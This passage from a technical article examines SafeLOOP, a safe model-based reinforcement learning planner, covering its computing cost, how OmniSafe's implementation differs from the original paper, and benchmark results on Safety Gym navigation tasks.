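Setting the limit from SafeLOOP's own result is a sensible way to compare rewards at a similar level of safety, but it also means that SafeLOOP was certain to meet the limit in the end. The competitors had to meet a stricter limit than the 25 for which researchers usually tune them, which generally lowers reward. Running every method at several limits would have shown whether SafeLOOP's lead holds when the designer can tolerate more risk. It would also have shown how to set SafeLOOP's limit per plan to get a desired total, which users would need to know.

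Sikchi and colleagues also don't explain how SafeLOOP predicts costs. They describe training the networks to predict the next state and the reward, but their pseudocode uses a predicted cost too. If the planner computed this cost with a known formula, such as a check on the distance to the nearest obstacle, it had information that the model-free methods had to learn by entering hazards.

The navigation results also include only average costs, so SafeLOOP's figure of less than 10 could come from frequent, slight contact with the edges of hazards or from a few serious failures. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticize the usual measure because it doesn't show this difference, and propose one based on the number of consecutive unsafe steps.

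### The computing cost

SafeLOOP saves experience by doing much more computation before each action. Its settings for the safety tasks differ from LOOP's standard ones in two places, the horizon and the number of search rounds:

| Setting | LOOP | SafeLOOP |
|---|---|---|
| Plans per round | 100 | 100 |
| Models in the ensemble | 5 | 5 |
| Simulations per model | 4 | 4 |
| Planning horizon | 3 | 8 |
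| Search rounds | 5 | 8 |
| Model predictions per decision | 30,000 | 128,000 |

The last row covers only the predictions for scoring plans. The pseudocode also runs the model once to generate each plan, which adds another 5%.

With the standard settings, LOOP's planner made 14.3 decisions per second on a simulated running robot, using a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Sikchi and colleagues give no speed for SafeLOOP, but the table allows an estimate. Both planners run 2,000 simulations per round, which a graphics card can process in parallel. The steps within a simulation and the successive rounds must run in sequence. Each decision therefore takes 15 sequential steps for LOOP (3 × 5) and 64 for SafeLOOP (8 × 8), so SafeLOOP should take a little over four times as long. On the same hardware, it would make just over three decisions per second, and 100,000 decisions would take about eight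 hours of planning instead of two.

This delay does no harm in a simulator, because the simulation pauses until the next action. A real car would keep moving, and at 1 m per second it would travel about 0.3 m between decisions, which is more than the 0.2 m between the target circle and the boundary in the drifting task. A newer graphics card or a smaller search would shorten the delay, but a smaller search might also find fewer safe plans. Sikchi and colleagues did not try SafeLOOP on a physical robot, where it would also have had to handle sensor noise and wear that changes how the robot moves.

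## The OmniSafe implementation and its benchmark results

OmniSafe, Peking University's open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, contains a separate implementation of SafeLOOP. According to Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OmniSafe*, the field lacked a common code base because OpenAI had not maintained the one it released alongside Safety Gym in 2019. Weidong Huang, a team member who later led the work on SafeDreamer, added SafeLOOP in November 2022, according to the changelog reproduced in Safety CLI's *Omnisafe*. OmniSafe's *Supported Algorithms* lists SafeLOOP among the model-based methods, under "Online Plan".

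Ji and colleagues state that they tested the library's algorithms for consistency with the original papers. For SafeLOOP they had little to check against, because Sikchi and colleagues published learning curves without final numbers. The library comparison in the *OmniSafe* preprint (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) covers only ordinary model-free algorithms such as PPO. The code is therefore the best guide to what the benchmark measured, and it differs from the SafeLOOP paper in several places.

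### How the code differs from the paper

The SafeLOOP class in OmniSafe (2023) is a short extension of LOOP that swaps in a planner with a cost limit, as in the paper. Most of the differences are inside that planner:

| | Paper | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|
| View of the hazards | Lidar readings | Coordinates of every hazard |
| Planning horizon | 8 | 7 |
| Cost of a plan | Highest discounted total in any simulation | Highest cost at each step, added up and multiplied by 1000/H |
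| Condition for passing | Below the limit | At or below the limit |
| Actor's proposals | Plans sampled from the actor | Copies of a single plan |
| Multiplier on a plan's score in the weights | 1 | About 1,430 for reward and 14,300 for cost |
| Move after each round | A tenth of the way to the new average | All the way |

The paper does not specify how SafeLOOP predicts cost. OmniSafe uses a formula from its environment code by default, though its model code can also learn to predict cost from experience. The environment gives the robot the positions of the goal and every hazard relative to itself, whereas lidar would show only the nearest hazard in each direction. The networks predict how these positions will change. The formula then returns a cost of 1 if any predicted hazard position is within 0.2 (the hazard's radius) of the robot, and 0 otherwise.

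This is a large advantage, because the robot has to learn how it moves but not what a hazard is. In the benchmark, though, the robot repeats each action five times, so the planner checks its predicted position only once every five simulator steps and could miss a path that crosses the edge of a hazard between checks.

### A limit that works as a ban

With the formula in place, the planner in OmniSafe accepts a plan if

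$$\frac{1000}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\max_{k}\;c\big(s^{(k)}_{t+i}\big)\;\le\;d_0$$

where $k$ runs over all the simulations of that plan. The factor 1000/H scales the cost of the plan up to an episode of 1,000 steps, so that the user can state the limit per episode.

OmniSafe takes the highest predicted cost at each step and then adds these up, whereas Sikchi and colleagues add up the costs of each run first and then take the highest total. Suppose one model predicts a collision on the first of three steps, with costs (1, 0, 0), and another predicts it on the last, with costs (0, 0, 1). The paper's method gives 1, while OmniSafe's gives 2, although neither model predicts more than one unsafe step. OmniSafe is therefore more cautious when the models disagree about the timing of a collision.

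This doesn't change which plans pass at the benchmark's settings. With a horizon of seven, a single predicted unit of cost becomes 1000/7, or about 143. The limit was 1, so one unsafe step in one simulation was enough to reject a plan under either rule.

Because of the same arithmetic, adjusting the limit has little effect. The cost at each step is either 0 or 1, so the scaled cost of a plan can only be 0, 143, 286 and so on. Limits of 1, 25 and 100 all ban any plan with a predicted contact. An engineer who could tolerate a cost of 25 per episode wouldn't get a faster robot by raising the limit to 25. The environment code includes a graded cost that rises with how deep the robot is inside the hazard, which would make the planner more responsive to changes in the limit, but the planner uses the 0-or-1 cost.

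### Sharper weights and an unused cost network

The other changes move the search more strongly toward the best plan. In the paper's settings, a plan whose predicted return is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 1% more weight. OmniSafe scales returns, too, up to a full episode and then multiplies them by 10, so the same difference gives the better plan about 1.6 million times the weight. The new average is then close to the single best plan that passed, and the planner adopts that average outright. This reduces the risk of averaging two safe plans into an unsafe one.

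That risk returns in the fallback, which the planner uses when too few plans pass. The fallback ranks plans by cost alone, with a multiplier so large that only the plans with the lowest predicted cost affect the average. In the earlier example of one safe plan among 99 unsafe ones, this raises the safe plan's weight from about 7% to practically all of the total. But if there are four safe plans, for example, and the planner needs more, the four get equal weights whatever their direction, and their average may not be safe.

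OmniSafe can also train a network to predict long-run cost, which the paper's planner lacks. If the user enables this cost critic, OmniSafe updates it alongside the reward networks, but SafeLOOP's planner doesn't use it. Adding the critic's estimate to the end of each plan would be a small code change, but it might not work well. The critic predicts the cost of following the actor, which learns from reward alone and so isn't trained to avoid hazards. When a robot is near a hazard, the planner might therefore reject plans that it could have continued safely.

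### The benchmark

The maintainers compared six planners on SafetyPointGoal1 and SafetyCarGoal1, which are versions of the two navigation tasks in the original paper. Two of the six, PETS and LOOP, ignore cost. Besides SafeLOOP there are three safe planners, all built on PETS and so without an actor or a terminal value. The planner documentation in OmniSafe names the method behind each:

- CCEPETS uses the constrained cross-entropy method, which keeps only plans with a predicted cost under the limit.
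- RCEPETS uses the robust version by Zuxin Liu and colleagues, which judges a plan by its worst predicted cost across the ensemble.
- CAPPETS uses a method by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues that raises the predicted cost where the model is uncertain, and adjusts the size of this penalty to the costs the robot actually incurs.

RCEPETS supplies the comparison missing from the original experiments.

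Each planner trained for a million simulator steps, or about 200,000 decisions, and the safe ones had a cost limit of 1 per episode. The script lists five random seeds. OmniSafe's *Model-based Algorithms* gives the results after training. The numbers after ± are presumably standard deviations across the seeds, though the documentation doesn't define them.

| Planner | Car: reward | Car: cost | Point: reward | Point: cost |
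|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS (no limit) | 33.07 ± 1.33 | 61.20 ± 7.23 | 27.66 ± 0.07 | 49.16 ± 2.69 |
| LOOP (no limit) | 25.41 ± 1.23 | 62.64 ± 8.34 | 25.08 ± 1.47 | 55.23 ± 2.64 |
| SafeLOOP | 22.09 ± 0.30 | 0.16 ± 0.15 | 22.94 ± 0.72 | 0.04 ± 0.07 |
| CCEPETS | 27.60 ± 1.21 | 1.03 ± 0.29 | 24.98 ± 0.05 | 1.87 ± 1.27 |
| RCEPETS | 29.08 ± 1.63 | 1.02 ± 0.88 | 25.39 ± 0.28 | 2.46 ± 0.58 |
| CAPPETS | 23.33 ± 6.34 | 0.48 ± 0.17 | 9.45 ± 8.62 | 0.64 ± 0.77 |

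SafeLOOP had the lowest cost on both tasks. Its averages of 0.16 and 0.04 are equivalent to one unit of cost in about six episodes and one in 25. Only SafeLOOP and CAPPETS stayed under the limit on both tasks, and CAPPETS was unreliable: the variation in its reward on the Point task was almost as large as the average reward. On the Car task, CCEPETS and RCEPETS exceeded the limit by 0.03 and 0.02, far less than the variation between runs. RCEPETS clearly exceeded it on the Point task.

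These costs are also much lower than in the original experiments, where SafeLOOP's average cost settled below 10. The exact hazard positions and the supplied cost formula probably explain much of the difference, and the sharper search may have helped.

SafeLOOP kept its cost low at the expense of reward, earning 24% less than RCEPETS on the Car task and 10% less on the Point task. If cost counts every simulator step, RCEPETS spent about 0.25% of its time in hazards on the Point task, compared with 5.5% for LOOP. All four safe planners would easily meet the usual Safety Gym cost limit of 25, and by that standard RCEPETS is the better choice. SafeLOOP's lower cost matters where even a rare contact with a hazard would do serious harm.

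The gap in reward between SafeLOOP and RCEPETS seems to come mainly from LOOP rather than from the cost limit. SafeLOOP earned 13% less than LOOP on the Car task and 9% less on the Point task, while RCEPETS earned 12% and 8% less than PETS. Both methods lost nearly the same share of their unconstrained reward, but PETS earned more than LOOP to begin with. The SafeLOOP percentages only approximate the effect of the cost limit, because the maintainers tuned SafeLOOP differently from LOOP, and OmniSafe's unconstrained planner blends each new average with the old plan, while SafeLOOP's planner replaces the old plan.

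The table covers only the trained planners. It doesn't show how often each one entered a hazard during the million training steps, which would matter more for a robot that has to learn in the real world.

### Why PETS earned more than LOOP

PETS earned 30% more reward than LOOP on the Car task and 10% more on the Point task, even though it has no terminal value. This fits poorly with LOOP's central idea, that adding a terminal value improves planning. On the original drifting task, LOOP did better than PETS.

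PETS and LOOP used the same action repeat and the same planning horizon of seven steps. OmniSafe's maintainers note that planners like PETS need a long horizon while LOOP can manage with a short one, at least on simulated walking tasks, and that they used one horizon for all six algorithms to keep the comparison fair. LOOP normally plans only three steps ahead, so the shared horizon may have suited PETS better.

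PETS searched much more widely than LOOP. Each search starts by adding random variations to the current plan, with a variance of 4 for PETS and 0.01 for LOOP. These are standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, on a control that runs from −1 to 1. If the current command is zero, about 62% of PETS's samples land outside the range and become full throttle or full lock, while nearly all of LOOP's stay within 0.3 of zero. A task that rewards rapid progress may favour a planner that tries extreme commands. The maintainers gave LOOP the low variance because they found that it did better with plans close to the actor's.

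A further reason is that the training code leaves out the steps where the robot reaches a goal. The sudden jump to the next goal's position would disrupt the dynamics model's training, but the code removes these steps from the value function's data as well. LOOP's value function therefore never learns about the bonus for reaching a goal or that another goal follows, so the values it gives the planner don't reflect why arriving sooner is worth more in the long run.

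Even a well-trained value function might have added little here, because the robot earns reward for any progress and a seven-step plan already shows which way to go. But errors in the value function can do a lot of damage. With a discount of 0.99 and a steady reward per step, the value of the remaining steps is about 14 times the reward within the plan, so a modest error in comparing two end states can outweigh everything the model predicts. Testing LOOP without its terminal value would have separated these explanations, but the benchmark didn't include that. It does show that the terminal value isn't always worth having, at least in this implementation and on tasks with frequent rewards.

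### Tuning and new tasks

The maintainers advise users to adjust the number of times each action is repeated, the initial variance, the multipliers on reward and cost, and the horizon. On the navigation tasks, repeating each action five times always worked better than not repeating it, probably because a single step changes the observation too little for the model to learn from. The initial variance should be low for LOOP, and for SafeLOOP they settled on 0.075, between LOOP's value and PETS's. The multipliers (10 for reward and 100 for cost in the benchmark) and the horizon need tuning for each environment. Tuning takes trial runs, which on a real robot would incur costs that the benchmark doesn't count.

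SafeLOOP needs more than tuning to work on a new task. OmniSafe's model-based environments are six goal-reaching tasks with a point robot, a car or a four-legged "ant", and they run one copy of the simulator at a time. For any other task, the user has to write the cost formula or have the networks learn the cost. If an environment supplies no formula, OmniSafe's adapter code returns a cost of zero, which gives the planner nothing to avoid. The planner also assumes 1,000-step episodes, so in a task with 200-step episodes it would overstate the cost of every plan fivefold relative to the limit.

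One user told the maintainers that SafeLOOP wouldn't converge in a custom environment. The user switched off the cost limit for the first part of training, and the agent learned well. When the limit came back on, the planner's actions immediately became very bad, even though most of the candidate plans still met the limit. The user didn't find out why, and one report isn't enough to tell how common the problem is. A possible cause is that the value function was trained while the agent could ignore the limit, so it gave high values to plans that led towards hazards the agent could no longer cross.

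Another user had trouble with plans that ran into the boundary of the model, where every action led to the same predicted state. The user was advised to write a function that detects when an episode has ended, and to set the reward of any plan that reaches such a state to zero. This works if ordinary plans earn positive rewards, but if they earn negative ones, such as a penalty for every second taken, a reward of zero would make ending the episode look like the best option.

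### Use in later research

The only published results for SafeLOOP in OmniSafe appear to be the maintainers' own. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the library in its experiments, but compared its new method only with four off-policy algorithms that adjust a penalty on cost. It left out on-policy methods such as CPO on the grounds that they converge slowly and vary a lot between runs, an objection that doesn't apply to SafeLOOP. The test tasks may have been a more practical obstacle, since SafeLOOP would have needed new cost formulas for classical control and simulated walking.

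Latyshev and colleagues compared safe methods on the Safety Gym navigation tasks in 2025, but chose SafeDreamer as the model-based competitor for SPOWL. Their robots used lidar and trained for five million steps, so SPOWL's scores can't be compared directly with SafeLOOP's in the OmniSafe benchmark. Their results also give a reason for caution about robots with more complicated bodies, because SafeDreamer stopped improving with the ant and a robot dog while model-free methods kept learning. OmniSafe supports the ant for its model-based planners, but the maintainers' benchmark doesn't include it, so it is unknown whether SafeLOOP would have the same difficulty.
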